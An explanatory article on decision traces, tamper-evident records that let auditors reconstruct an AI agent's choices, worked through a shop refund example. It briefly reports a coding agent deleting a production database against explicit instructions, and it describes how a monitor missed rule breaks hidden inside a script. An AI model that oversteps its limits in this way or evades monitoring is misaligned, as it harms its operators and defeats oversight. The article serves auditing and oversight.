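# Decision traces: immutable records for auditing what AI agents decide

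## Agents, runs and decision traces

A decision trace is a record of the choices an AI agent made while working on a task. For each choice, it includes the information the agent had, the next steps available to it, and the one it took. Auditors, regulators and engineers want such records so that they can work out afterwards how an agent came to act as it did, and they want them stored so that nobody can secretly change them after a complaint. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes auditability among its principles for autonomous agents, meaning that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and after it has stopped.

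### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot look up an order or move money on its own. It becomes an agent when ordinary software runs it in a loop and carries out the actions it requests. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recorded a speaker's definition at an Anthropic conference, "Agents are models using tools in a loop." That definition is enough for most purposes.

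Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the agent loop in OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, builds a prompt from the instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message. The model responds with either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command or fetch a record. The harness executes the call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The loop can repeat hundreds of times and ends when the model produces a message with no tool call. A run is one execution of the loop from start to finish, and a trace is the recorded sequence of its inputs, outputs, tool calls and results.

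Everything the model reads or requests passes through the harness, so the harness is the natural place to keep a record. But the harness may not have access to all of the model's reasoning. Many models write out some reasoning before they act, and in Bolin's account OpenAI's servers return it as a short summary plus an encrypted block that the harness can send back on the next round but cannot read. Bolin also points out that the closing message is only part of an agent's output, because the tool calls have changed things too. For example, a coding agent leaves edited files behind, and a shop's agent may have moved money.

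Suppose a shop uses an agent for customer service. A customer returns a £180 order 41 days after it arrived and asks for a refund, but the shop's policy allows returns only within 30 days. The agent can refund, refuse, or escalate to a member of staff. In one possible run, the model first requests the order record, and the harness appends it, showing that the order cost £180 and was delivered 41 days ago. The model then requests the returns policy and the customer's account, which has a note saying that this is a long-standing customer who spends a good deal. The agent is now at a branch point, where more than one next step is possible. The model requests the refund, the payment system confirms it, and the model writes a friendly message telling the customer that £180 is on its way.

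If the same case is run again, the agent may escalate it instead. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software then samples, or randomly draws, a token from that distribution. If the probabilities at the branch point were 70% for a refund and 25% for escalation, the agent would send the case to a member of staff in about one run in four, on identical facts. Operators can set the "temperature" of the sampling to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token. Even then, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains, the services that companies rent out are not repeatable. Willison (2025), in a note on that work, identifies the main cause as varying server load, which changes how many requests a server processes together in one batch. Batch size affects the order in which the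 hardware adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding errors. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one is chosen.

Such differences grow in an agent, because a different tool call returns a different result, and every later prompt includes that result. A second run therefore gives some indication of how the agent tends to behave, but it is a poor way to learn what happened in the first. That requires a record of the inputs and outputs made during the first run.

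### What the chat log leaves out

Three weeks later, a compliance officer wants to know why the shop refunded an order returned eleven days late. Stegeman starts from almost the same case in *What are decision traces in a context graph?*, written for the database vendor Neo4j, and observes that the chat log records the conversation but not what the agent checked before it paid the refund or how it had handled similar requests.

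The shop's chat log contains a request for a refund and a message confirming one, but several different sequences of events could have produced those messages. The agent may have found a policy clause that covers late returns of faulty goods, or it may never have opened the policy. The order system may have returned a wrong delivery date that made the return look on time. A supervisor may have approved the refund after an escalation that the customer never saw. Or, as in the run above, the agent had the policy and the dates in its prompt and paid anyway, possibly because of the note about a valued customer. The shop should respond differently depending on what happened, for example by repairing the order system, rewriting the agent's instructions or doing nothing, but it cannot tell from the chat which case it has.

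With older software, the officer could have asked a programmer to read the code. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) write that developers of conventional applications write most of the logic in advance, while an agent works out much of its logic as it runs. The shop's code therefore has no line that grants refunds to loyal customers on day 41.

The same gap appears after real accidents. In July 2025 a coding agent on the platform Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions against such changes. Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, uses the incident to separate what the agent did, which investigators can recover, from the authority, policy and reasoning behind it, which they may not be able to recover. Solozobov then took one worked example from each of six public trace formats and ran a program to check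 which facts about a decision could be recovered. The action was recoverable in all six and the model's reasoning in none, while the policy basis, which the compliance officer needs, was absent from three. Because each format was tested on a single hand-made example, the counts don't show how often live systems fall short, but they show that a format can preserve an action and still lose the grounds for it.

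### Decision traces and their neighbours

A decision trace consists of the decision records from one run, in order and linked to each other. The harness, or other software beside it, writes one record at each branch point, containing what the agent saw, the options it had and what it chose. The records are stored so that later changes can be detected. In the refund run, the key record contains the order data, the policy text, the account note, the three options and the choice of a refund. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) sets a sensible minimum, which is that a trace is adequate only if a reader can reconstruct both the decision and its context.

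Most servers already write an application log of dated lines about whatever the programmers thought worth noting. A line such as "Refund issued, £180" is accurate but does not help the officer. Simply logging more does not help either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a system which records every token ends up with thousands of events and no meaningful decision boundary among them. Each entry in a decision trace records a choice, so somebody has to decide in advance what counts as a choice.

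Engineers use performance traces to find slow or failing services. A performance trace divides a request into timed spans, such as the time spent in the order database, the model and the payment system. OpenTelemetry is a widely used standard for this. Solozobov (2026) notes in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* that OpenTelemetry traces cover what happened in the system but not the rationale for a decision or the alternatives to it. The refund would look healthy on a performance trace because every span finished without an error. OpenTelemetry now has conventions for model and agent spans too, and a team could use it to carry decision records, but the team would still have to write those records.

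A provenance graph comes closer. Its nodes are artefacts (the policy text, the account note, the final message) and steps (the lookup, the refund call), and typed links show which artefacts each step used or generated. The web standards body W3C published a general model of this kind, PROV, in 2013. Such a graph is good for tracing where the figure of £180 came from, but less useful for recording choices. An escalation that never happened produced no artefact, so it leaves no node unless someone adds one. Solozobov also cites earlier work which found that PROV has no specific classes for the motives behind a course of action. Provenance graphs and decision records combine well, and decision records can supply many of a graph's nodes and links.

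An agent's own explanation of why it paid a refund is weak evidence of how it reached that decision, because nobody observed the computation behind it. A model can cite a passage it did not use, or act on a note it never mentions. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents, classes links that rest on such explanations as "declared", its weakest grade of evidence. A decision trace may still include the explanation, provided it is labelled as the agent's own account.

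### What influenced a decision and what supports it

The compliance officer who asks "Why did the agent refund this order?" may want the cause of the payment or its justification. The most useful part of the survey by Wang and colleagues is that it separates these two from each other and from the plain sequence of events. They model a run as a provenance graph with nine types of link, which they call execution provenance. They use "evidence tracing" for a reduced view of that graph, which keeps the links about support and the derivation of content and omits those about causes and procedure.

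The types fall into four families, and a different test settles each.

- *Procedural* links record that the harness handed the account note to the model, or that the lookup produced it. The harness's own log is enough to establish most of them.
- *Derivation* links hold when one piece of content is a transformation of another. The "£180" in the closing message comes from the order record.
- *Causal* links hold if the step would not have happened, or would have gone differently, without the note. To find out, somebody usually has to remove the note and run the step again.
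- *Support* links hold if a third party who reads the note and the shop's rules would judge that the note warrants a refund. Whether the agent read the note makes no difference.

If the agent refunds whenever the note is there and escalates whenever it is missing, the note caused the refund. But the note does not support the refund if the policy makes no exception for good customers. Wang and colleagues work through a similar case, in which a tool's output changes the final decision without justifying it. They recommend recording that the output was used, that the action depended on it, and that there is no link of support. A policy clause can also support a refund without causing it. If the goods were faulty and the policy has a clause for faulty goods, that clause supports the refund even if the agent never opened the policy. The refund would then be correct by luck, and it would be unwise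 to rely on the agent for the next case.

More detailed logging does not produce the missing links. Wang and colleagues argue that a team with a limited budget should log at the level of steps and spend the rest on the means to replay runs and on a protocol for people to judge support against a fixed threshold. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks developers to build logs that capture, among other things, the influence of retrieved information on decisions, but a harness can log only that the information was present. Finding out whether it had any influence takes an experiment, and one re-run without the note is not enough, because the model samples its outputs and the agent might have escalated that time anyway.

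### Where the idea comes from

The oldest ancestor of the decision trace is the audit trail used in computer security. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a design for a secure audit log in 1999. NIST, the American standards agency, has long prescribed what audit records should contain, though, as Solozobov complains, it does not supply a data model for them. Another ancestor is event sourcing, a database pattern in which a system records every change in an append-only log, where entries are only ever added, and computes its present state from that log. Agent platforms have adopted much the same structure. In Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the "session" is an append-only log of everything that happened, kept outside the harness so that a new harness can continue the work if the old one crashes. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* adds that a whole run can be reconstructed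 from this log.

A third line is decision provenance, which means linking an automated decision back to the inputs and events behind it. Engineers used PROV for this before language-model agents existed, partly to meet the European duty to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) includes decision provenance among the existing techniques it maps onto systems of several cooperating agents.

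The phrase "decision trace" spread in late 2025 and 2026, and people use it to mean different things. Solozobov uses it for a single structured record of each decision. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar object but uses the term "evidence record". The investment firm Foundation Capital brought the phrase into commercial use with an essay on "context graphs". Cognition (2026) quotes the essay as defining these as "a living record of decision traces stitched across entities and time", which lets a company search its own precedents. The quotation appears in Cognition's announcement of support for Agent Trace, a specification for recording which contributions to a body of code came from an AI. Despite the similar name, this is different from a decision trace.

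Forrester's *We’ve Been Building The Foundation For 40 Years* criticizes the context graph on the grounds that companies have never managed to keep maps of their own systems up to date. It argues that if decision traces are added, the reasoning will go stale along with the map. This objection applies more to traces used as precedent than to traces used as evidence. A refund granted under last year's policy is a bad guide to this year's returns, but the record of why the agent granted it is still as reliable as when it was written.

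An auditor who opens the trace of the £180 refund has three questions to settle. The first is what the harness recorded and what it missed. The second is whether the auditor can trust the record, since the shop that paid the refund also keeps the log. None of the systems that Wang and colleagues compared is reported to have any protection that would expose tampering. The third is what the auditor can infer from the record about the cause of this refund and what the agent will do with the next order that comes back on day 41.

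## Where an agent makes a decision that can be recorded

The harness's record of the £180 refund depends on which moments its programmers treated as branch points, where more than one next step was open to the agent. To implement that definition in software, someone has to decide what makes a step "open" and how much two steps must differ to count as separate.

### What counts as a branch point

A step was open if, just before the selection, the harness was ready to carry it out or pass it to a permission check. This applies whether a model, a line of code or a person makes the selection. Two steps are different if, outside the model, they differ in what happens (which may be nothing), in their arguments, or in who carries them out.

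Under this definition, the probability of each choice does not matter. Even if the model would pay the refund in 999 runs out of 1,000, the moment is a branch point because the escalation tool was on its list. The model's written reasoning does not have to mention escalation, so an auditor can apply the test by reading the list of tools in a recorded prompt, without observing everything the model weighed. If the harness offers only one tool and forces the model to call it, the choice of tool is not a branch point, but the choice of arguments may be.

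A difference in wording does not count as a decision, so flagging every token the model was unsure about is not a reliable way to find decisions. In an example from *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025), that approach flagged a position where the candidates were "company" and "company's". The paper's own method is to have the model finish the text several times from each candidate and check whether the result changes.

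Free-text arguments are harder to compare. A search for "late returns" and one for "returns after 30 days" may or may not fetch the same page. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) compares pairs of runs from a company's document-search system to find the first step at which they act differently. It treats two queries as different in content if their word-overlap score is below 0.40. Any such threshold is a convention, and this one would probably treat searches for two neighbouring order numbers as the same search.

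### Code branches and permission checks

The simplest branch points are conditional statements in the harness. A harness may send orders above £500 straight to staff, retry a failed lookup, or cut the oldest text from a prompt that has grown too long. The model doesn't make these choices, and programmers may not think of them as the agent's decisions, but they determine what the model can see and do. If the harness had cut the account note from the prompt before the model chose, an auditor who knew only that the lookup had succeeded would wrongly assume that the model had seen the note.

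A permission check sits between the model's request and its execution. For example, when the model requests a £180 refund, a separate component compares the request with the agent's limit. The request and the check are separate branch points, and an entry that reads "refund denied" merges them. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (Fernandez, 2026) adds a third outcome to allowing and denying, called a halt, for cases in which the check cannot establish whether the agent has authority. In its worked example, a payment over the limit is denied, while a payment whose risk indicator is too uncertain is halted. An auditor can therefore distinguish requests refused under a rule from requests stopped because information was missing. The paper allows busy systems to keep only a sample of their full records, provided that they log every halt. It does not require them to log every denial, which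 seems a mistake.

### Recording refusals

Bradley B (2026) argues for keeping records of denials in *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization*. The document is an internet draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. It is one person's submission and is not a standard.

Most audit software writes a record when an action happens. If the system refuses an action, or permits it and nobody carries it out, the software records nothing. An auditor who finds no refund in the log cannot tell whether the agent never requested one, was refused, or had an approval that lapsed. B therefore records the authorisation decision instead of the action. The component that grants permission writes and signs a record of every decision, whether it approves or refuses. If a supervisor approves a refund and the payment never goes out,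 the log still contains the approval.

B reports that people need records of denials most often but keep them least often. This is based on experience running one such system, and the draft gives no figures. The claim is plausible for the shop, where a customer who complains about a refusal will ask about an event that a payment log omits.

If the permission component cannot block a payment, a denial record does not show that the payment did not happen. B calls a deployment fail-closed if the component can block the action, and advisory if the rest of the system may act regardless. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also warns that a change can still run after a human reviewer's rejection has been recorded. The draft does not help with systems that never ask for permission.

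Another draft submitted to the IETF, *SCITT-Refusal-Events* (2026), requires systems that generate content to record exactly one outcome for every logged attempt: a denial, a successful generation or an error. An attempt without an outcome then points to a lost record or an unfinished process. The August 2026 version states that this check cannot expose a system that bypasses the log altogether.

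### Tools, delegation, stopping and waiting

Most decisions the model itself makes are choices of what to do next. The assistant in *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (2026) must pick one of seven actions: answer, ask for clarification, ask for confirmation, call one tool, call several, escalate or refuse. A choice from a fixed list is easy to record because the options are known in advance. In one design the paper tests, each action corresponds to a single token and the software takes the highest-scoring of the seven, so a harness could also store the scores of the six actions not chosen.

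The menu of tools does not cover the arguments an agent passes to them, which can matter as much as the choice of tool. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents repeatedly on the same 500 repair tasks. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens and then varied its phrasing slightly. Both runs then called the same search tool, but one searched a single file and the other a whole directory. The run that searched a single file put its new code in the wrong place and failed, while the other fixed the fault. A log with only the names of tools would show the same first step in both. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found, over ten runs of each of 100 tasks, that an agent's first search query largely determined its path.

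An agent can also delegate, for example by asking a fraud-checking agent to look at the return. It decides whether to delegate, to whom, and with what instructions and authority. The second agent then makes its own decisions in a separate run, and an auditor can connect that run to the refund only if the records link them. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) says that existing audit mechanisms often capture isolated events and do not represent these relationships consistently.

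The decision to stop is easy to overlook because the agent loop ends when the model makes no tool call. The closing message can also contain a decision. *Divergent Paths* (2026) studied agents that gather evidence in a simulated clinic and then give a diagnosis. When each model regenerated its final diagnosis several times from the same recorded history, it gave both right and wrong diagnoses in 17% to 34% of runs, depending on the model. In those runs, the log of tests and results is not enough to determine the agent's diagnosis.

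When an agent does nothing, there is no obvious moment to record the decision. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) treat inaction as a meaningful outcome rather than missing output. They tested models that follow a group conversation and must decide at each point whether to speak. Their data has about 173,000 decision points from 16,000 conversations. Speaking is right at only about 13% of those points, so a log that included every silence would consist mostly of silences.

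B's draft has a better rule, which is to write a record whenever the system enters a state that somebody may later need to reason about. When the agent escalates a return, the harness records that the case is waiting for staff. Until another record appears, this one is a named party's claim that the case is still waiting. Without this record, a waiting case looks the same as a lost one. B admits that the record does not show that anybody is working on the case.

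### Choices made while the model writes

A model may write thousands of tokens between two tool calls, and its choice can form anywhere among them. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for single tokens that change the outcome. They had GPT-3.5 answer a question once. Then, at each token of the answer, they substituted each alternative with a probability of at least 5% and had the model finish the text 30 times after each substitution. When the share of continuations that reach each final answer is plotted along the text, a sudden jump marks a fork.

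In one question the model had to identify an actress born on 19 June 1972. Up to the 34th token, resampled continuations most often ended with the correct answer, Robin Tunney. The model then wrote "Mia", for Mia Sara, and the continuations suddenly shifted to that wrong answer. Some sudden shifts occurred at tokens as trivial as an opening bracket. The proportion of questions with at least one shift ranged from zero on a coin-flip task to 63% on a task about joining the last letters of names. A harness receives "Mia" like any other word, with nothing to mark it as the one that settled the answer. Finding it took about a million tokens of resampling per answer.

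In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with hundreds of continuations at each point. Much of the apparent movement was sampling noise, and the odds of each answer changed smoothly except at a few sharp forks. They also found a way to cut the computation to about an eighth with little loss of accuracy, although their smoothing method did not help at the largest forks. If the pattern holds for agents, the branch points in a model's text are few but take a lot of computation to find. So far the evidence comes from two small models answering multiple-choice questions.

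Other researchers have asked when a model settles on an action, and their answers differ. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of two small models. The classifier could predict whether a model would call a tool before the model had written any reasoning. It scored above 0.9 in all four tests, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some of that score may come from the question, which often makes it clear whether any tool fits. But when the researchers pushed the activations toward the other choice, they reversed up to 79% of decisions, so the signal also influences the decision.

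Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found that a model committed to its choice later. The model had to move through a small grid, and the researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points to force a choice. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the reasoning text also stated a choice, the statement came a median of 523 tokens after that point. Mendi and Bent likewise found that the decision to speak became detectable during the reasoning. Perhaps the timing differs because the need for a tool is often clear from the request, while a route through a grid has to be worked out. Either way, a decision record shows when the choice took effect, and the model may have settled on it well before.

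### Choices made inside a script

A harness also loses detail when the agent calls a script, because it logs the call and the output but not the steps in between. In *VIGIL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a monitor that checks an agent's tool calls against written rules. It caught 69 of 72 runs that broke a rule, and they attribute the three misses to evidence that never reached the trace.

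In one example, the agent called a script named secure_archive.py. The script wrote a ZIP file, failed to encrypt it, and immediately deleted the original. The rule required an integrity check between writing the ZIP file and deleting the original. Both steps ran inside the script, so neither appeared in the trace as an event, and VIGIL had nothing to compare with the rule.

VIGIL's design makes this kind of gap worse. It treats the trace as complete and takes a missing event as proof that the event did not happen. This lets it detect a skipped check, but it also means that it treats a hidden deletion as if it never happened. Li and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and suggest deeper instrumentation of the sandbox, the closed environment where the agent's tools run. A recorder at that level could log each file the script writes or deletes.

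When an agent runs a script, the agent decided to run it, and whoever wrote the script decided the rest. If a shop's agent calls a "process return" script that waives the time limit for valued customers, the decision a compliance officer is looking for is in the script. The record therefore needs to identify the exact version that ran. If the agent wrote the script itself during the run, the script's text is a record of the agent's choices, and the harness should keep it.

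### How fine the record should be

The runs that Bjarnason and colleagues collected averaged about 426,000 tokens and 31 tool calls each. Recording every token would make those 31 calls hard to find. Comparing runs token by token does not identify the important entries either, because the wording diverges almost at once. For one of their models, the median pair of runs had diverged by the fifth token at the recommended temperature and by the 56th at temperature zero.

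A record of tool calls alone is too coarse. *AgentDiff* (2026) compared 1,800 runs in which the task had been reworded, changing either its meaning or only its presentation. Changes of meaning left the agent's first action the same, but from the second step onwards its written thoughts moved further from the original. The difference was small, about 0.17 additional affected steps, but a shift like this could matter a good deal in a single case. Suppose the shop's model reads the policy, then writes that it will look for a reason to make an exception. Its next tool call is a routine account lookup, and a log of calls would not show what the lookup was for.

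A sensible compromise is to write a decision record wherever the harness can act on a choice, and to keep the model's full text in the trace. Investigators can then examine the text of a disputed run without anyone labeling every token in advance. This works only where the model's provider releases the reasoning. Turning reasoning on to have more to record can also change the decisions. When Mendi and Bent turned it on for one model, the model interrupted at 23% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, down from 99%, but missed 58% of the moments when it should have spoken, up from 3%.

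### The branch points in the refund run

If the shop's harness sends orders above £500 to staff and its payment service lets the agent refund up to £200, the refund run has six branch points.

| Moment | What selects | Steps open | Step taken | What a log of tool calls shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The return arrives | Harness rule | Agent or staff | Agent | Nothing |
| The order record is in the prompt | Model | Read the policy, question the customer, escalate | Read the policy | The lookup |
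| The policy is in the prompt | Model | Refuse, escalate, question the customer, open the account | Open the account | The lookup |
| The account note is in the prompt | Model | Refund, refuse, escalate | Refund £180 | The refund request |
| The payment service receives the request | Permission check | Allow, deny, halt | Allow | The confirmation only |
| The payment has gone through | Model | Tell staff about the exception, or finish | Finish | Nothing |

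The third decision is easy to miss. The model already had the delivery date and the 30-day rule, which was enough to refuse or escalate, but it opened the customer's account instead and so brought the note about a valued customer into the prompt. A lookup changes nothing in the shop's systems, so a recorder that logs only payments and messages would skip it. The model could also have asked the customer at that point whether the goods were faulty, but only a record that lists the steps available to the model will show that it had this option.

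## What a decision record has to contain

The most important record for the compliance officer in the refund run's trace is the one for the fourth branch point, where the model requested the £180 refund. A good record might look like this.

| Field | Content for the refund | What the officer can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Record and run | Record 4 of run 7731 | Whether an earlier record is missing |
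| Parent record | Record 3, the choice to open the customer's account | How the account note got into the prompt |
| Time | 3 March 2026, 14:02:07 UTC | Which policy, limits and software were in force |
| Input | The whole prompt, in the order the model received it | Whether the model had the delivery date and the 30-day rule |
| Retrieved documents | Order record, returns policy (version 7) and account note, each with its source and time of retrieval | Which system to repair if a fact was wrong |
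| Versions | Exact model version and temperature, instructions version 12, harness version 3.4 | Whether the shop had just changed something |
| Tools on offer | Issue refund, escalate to staff | Whether the agent could have escalated |
| Options not chosen | Escalate, refuse | What the shop could have done instead |
| Authority | Refund limit of £200 under payment rule 3 | Who allowed the agent to pay this much |
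| Choice | Issue refund, £180, with the order number | What exactly the model requested |
| Result | In a later record: payment confirmed | Whether the money moved |

The input field has to contain the prompt itself, because a list of the documents in it does not show whether the harness shortened the policy or cut the note. If the model's provider returned an encrypted block of reasoning and the harness sent it back, the shop should keep that block too, even though nobody there can read it, because it was part of what the model received.

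The harness can record which tools it offered, but the model can also refuse a refund by writing a message, so a programmer has to add "refuse" to the list of options by hand. An officer can't infer from "escalate: not chosen" that the model considered escalating, because only the model's own text can suggest that.

The reason for rejecting an option is easier to record when the rejection follows from a rule. Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, proposes a software layer that chooses between ways of carrying out a request and writes a "decision artefact" for each choice. The sample artefact lists a reason for each rejected candidate, such as a breach of a rule on where data may be processed. The software can supply that reason because it applied the rule. In the refund run, no rule removed escalation, so the harness should leave the reason blank.

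If rules remove every option, the record should list each option with the rule that removed it. Chernov describes two policies that a financial company might write separately, one keeping certain personal data on servers in Europe and the other requiring a service that runs only in the United States. A request covered by both has no permitted option, and somebody would discover the conflict by reading the record.

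The authority field shows that the payment limit allowed the agent to pay £180, but whether it should have paid depends on the returns policy. The record needs both the limit and the result of the check against it. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* gives the example of a transaction with a fraud score of 0.72, which passes because the threshold for review is 0.75. If the transaction turns out to be fraudulent, a record that contains only "passed" won't help an investigator determine whether the score or the threshold was wrong.

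### Storing the content itself

Suppose the record contains a link to the shop's returns page instead of the policy text. Two weeks after the refund, the shop extends its returns period to 60 days. A week later the officer follows the link, sees the 60-day policy and concludes that the agent was right to pay. That conclusion is wrong, even though nobody has altered the record, because the page no longer shows the policy that applied when the agent made the refund.

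The same thing can happen with the account note, which staff may edit, and with the order, whose status changed when the refund went through. Chernov's definition of a decision artefact includes a snapshot of the context at the time of the decision, but the sample record contains references such as "ctx-user-profile", and a user's profile can change. The sample is better on policies because it gives a version number for each, which is enough as long as the organisation keeps every old version and never edits one in place.

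The safest method is to copy the content into the record. Storing a hash instead takes less space. A hash is a short string that software computes from a piece of content. Changing even one character produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly find another text with the same one. The shop can keep one copy of the policy in an archive, filed under its hash, and put only the hash in each record. When the officer retrieves the text, they can compute its hash again and compare it with the one in the record to check whether it is the text the model read.

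*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format whose records hold hashes of the agent's inputs and outputs, so that raw personal data stays out of the log. An auditor can use a hash to check whether a policy document is the one the agent was given, but cannot recover the document from the hash. An organization that adopts the format therefore needs a separate archive for the inputs and outputs themselves, with its own rules on access and deletion.

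Filing content by hash also keeps the archive small, because each prompt in a run repeats the previous one. If a run has 31 prompts, the first 1,000 tokens long and each later one 1,000 tokens longer than the last, the prompts total 496,000 tokens, but only 31,000 of those are new. The harness can store each new piece once and put an ordered list of hashes in every record. It should also store a hash of the assembled prompt, so that an auditor who reassembles it can check the result.

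The model is the one input the shop usually cannot keep, because it rents the model from a provider. The exact version name is the best substitute, but once the provider retires that version, nobody outside the provider can run the decision again. Some providers offer a general name that always points to their newest version. A record with only that name has the same defect as the link to the returns page.

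### Writing the record before acting

The harness should save the decision record before it sends the refund request to the payment service, then save the result in a second record that refers to the first. If it paid first and crashed before saving the decision, the shop would have a payment and no record of why. When the decision is saved first, a crash can leave it without a result, but somebody can ask the payment service whether the £180 went out. Databases use the same precaution, called write-ahead logging.

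Decision records are easier to match to payments if the harness sends the record's number with each payment as a reference. The officer can then compare the records with the payment service's list. A decision without a payment may come from a crash or a request that the service denied. A payment with no decision record is more worrying, because either the harness failed to write one or something paid the customer without going through the harness.

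Writing the record first also fixes its contents before anyone knows how the decision turned out. A harness that assembles the record later may fetch the account note again and get a version that staff have since edited. Under Solozobov's framework, evidence for oversight must be contemporaneous, meaning that it dates from the time of the decision.

The drawback is that the business now depends on the log. When the log is unavailable, the harness must either hold the refund or pay without a record. Holding is the better choice for a £180 payment, since the customer can wait a few minutes. For a lookup that changes nothing, the shop might reasonably let the run continue and save the record once the log is available again.

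Chernov's design follows this order and produces the artefact before any execution begins. Sharif's format fits it less well because every record must include an outcome, and none of the five permitted values (success, failure, timeout, denied and escalated) describes an action that is still under way. A harness that writes the refund request first therefore has to enter an outcome before it is known. After a crash, the format requires the restarted agent to add a record that documents the gap. That would alert the officer to a missing record but wouldn't show whether a payment went out in the meantime.

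### Evidence that a fuller record helps

Chernov tested whether decision artefacts answer more of an auditor's questions than an ordinary log. The comparison comes from Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. To run software, an operator submits a configuration, and an admission controller accepts or rejects it under the organisation's policies and logs the verdict. Chernov took policies and sample configurations from a public library and had a prototype make ten decisions on cases where the library supplied both a compliant and a non-compliant configuration.

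Chernov then posed six questions and checked which an auditor could answer from the record alone, without consulting the policies or rerunning the software. On average, an auditor could answer 6.0 of the six from the artefact and 2.0 from the admission log. Both showed whether the request was admitted and why a rejected configuration failed. Only the artefact showed which configuration the system used, what else it considered and whether a compliant alternative was available, and only it let an auditor derive the decision again.

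The score depends heavily on the questions, which Chernov chose. An admission controller receives one proposal at a time, so even a well-designed log could not contain the alternatives. The result is fair support for listing the options in a record, but it reflects the difference between two kinds of system more than the difference between good and bad logging.

None of the six questions is about what information the system had when it decided. The prototype scored full marks even though it recorded no context and kept only an identifier for the original request. A refund record that omitted both the customer's message and the account note could also score full marks, but the compliance officer would still not know why the shop paid. The test therefore provides no evidence about the input fields, which matter most in the refund case.

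Chernov regards the sixth question, whether an auditor can derive the decision again, as the strongest. The check takes the candidates that the artefact marks as having passed the policies, picks the one with the highest recorded score, and compares it with the actual choice. The two matched in all ten cases. This confirms that the choice follows from the marks in the record, but the check would still succeed if the software had misapplied a policy and recorded the wrong mark. Chernov therefore goes too far in concluding that an auditor can verify a decision without the policies or the original inputs. The refund also has no equivalent check, because the shop's agent doesn't choose by ranking scores that the harness can store.

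### Two proposed formats

Several people have tried to standardise these fields. Solozobov's Decision Event Schema, designed for systems that detect fraud and check regulatory compliance, divides a record into six groups:

- *Decision context* covers the information that was available, such as the order and the policy.
- *Decision logic* covers the model version, rules and thresholds that produced the choice.
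- *Decision boundary* covers the connections to other systems, such as the payment service.
- *Decision quality indicators* hold evidence about how good the decision was.
- *Human override record* covers any intervention by a person.
- *Temporal metadata* covers the time and order of events, with data for checking that the record is intact.

The schema has three levels of detail. A lightweight record has only the required fields, a sampled record adds a shortened version of the context and logic, and a full record completes all six groups. The lighter levels save storage, but the harness must pick a level when the agent decides, before anyone knows which refund will lead to a complaint. The shop could write full records for all payments and lightweight ones for routine lookups, but it would then lose detail about the decision to open the customer's account.

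*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* also distinguishes between a record good enough to reproduce a decision and one good enough to judge it. An engineer could rerun the refund decision with the saved prompt and model version. To judge it, the officer also needs to know whether the shop had approved the policy in the prompt, and whether the case met the conditions for sending it to a person. If a supervisor approved the refund, the schema would store the approval, but the paper acknowledges that even a full trace can't show on its own whether the supervisor thought about the case or just clicked a button.

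The paper then assesses how well four kinds of system could fill in the schema. Systems that follow fixed rules complete five of the six groups by design, while systems of AI agents complete none fully. Agents fall short because they divide decisions among themselves and use outside services, which scatters both the evidence and the responsibility. The assessment is theoretical and did not involve testing working systems. It seems too pessimistic for the shop, which has one agent and one harness that can save every prompt.

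Sharif's Agent Audit Trail is closer to something a programmer could implement directly. It is another internet draft, so it is a proposal, not a standard. The version of 29 March 2026 is marked as work in progress and expires on 29 September 2026. Each record has eleven mandatory fields, which mainly identify the agent and session, classify the action and its outcome, and place the record in a sequence. One field holds a hash of the previous record, which makes later changes detectable.

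The draft requires only one further detail for a decision, which is its type, such as "approve" or "reject". The model's name, the hash of the input and the policy that applied are all optional. The alternatives are optional too, and the format records only how many there were. A valid record of the refund could therefore show that version 2.1.0 of the agent approved something at 14:02 with the outcome "success", and nothing else of use to the officer. If the record included the count, the officer would learn that the agent had evaluated two alternatives, but not that escalation was one of them.

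The draft does have two features worth copying. The first record of a session should list the enabled tools and include a hash of the agent's configuration, so that an auditor has a baseline for every later decision. When a person overrides the agent, the record also keeps the action the agent would have taken. If staff reversed many of the agent's refunds, the shop could use those entries to see where its instructions were failing.

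### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit legal duties on logging, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These include certain uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring (Annex III), and AI in some regulated products (Annex I). An agent that handles shop refunds probably falls outside both groups, and a shop that trades only in Britain is probably outside the Act entirely. The duties are still a useful guide to what legislators expect.

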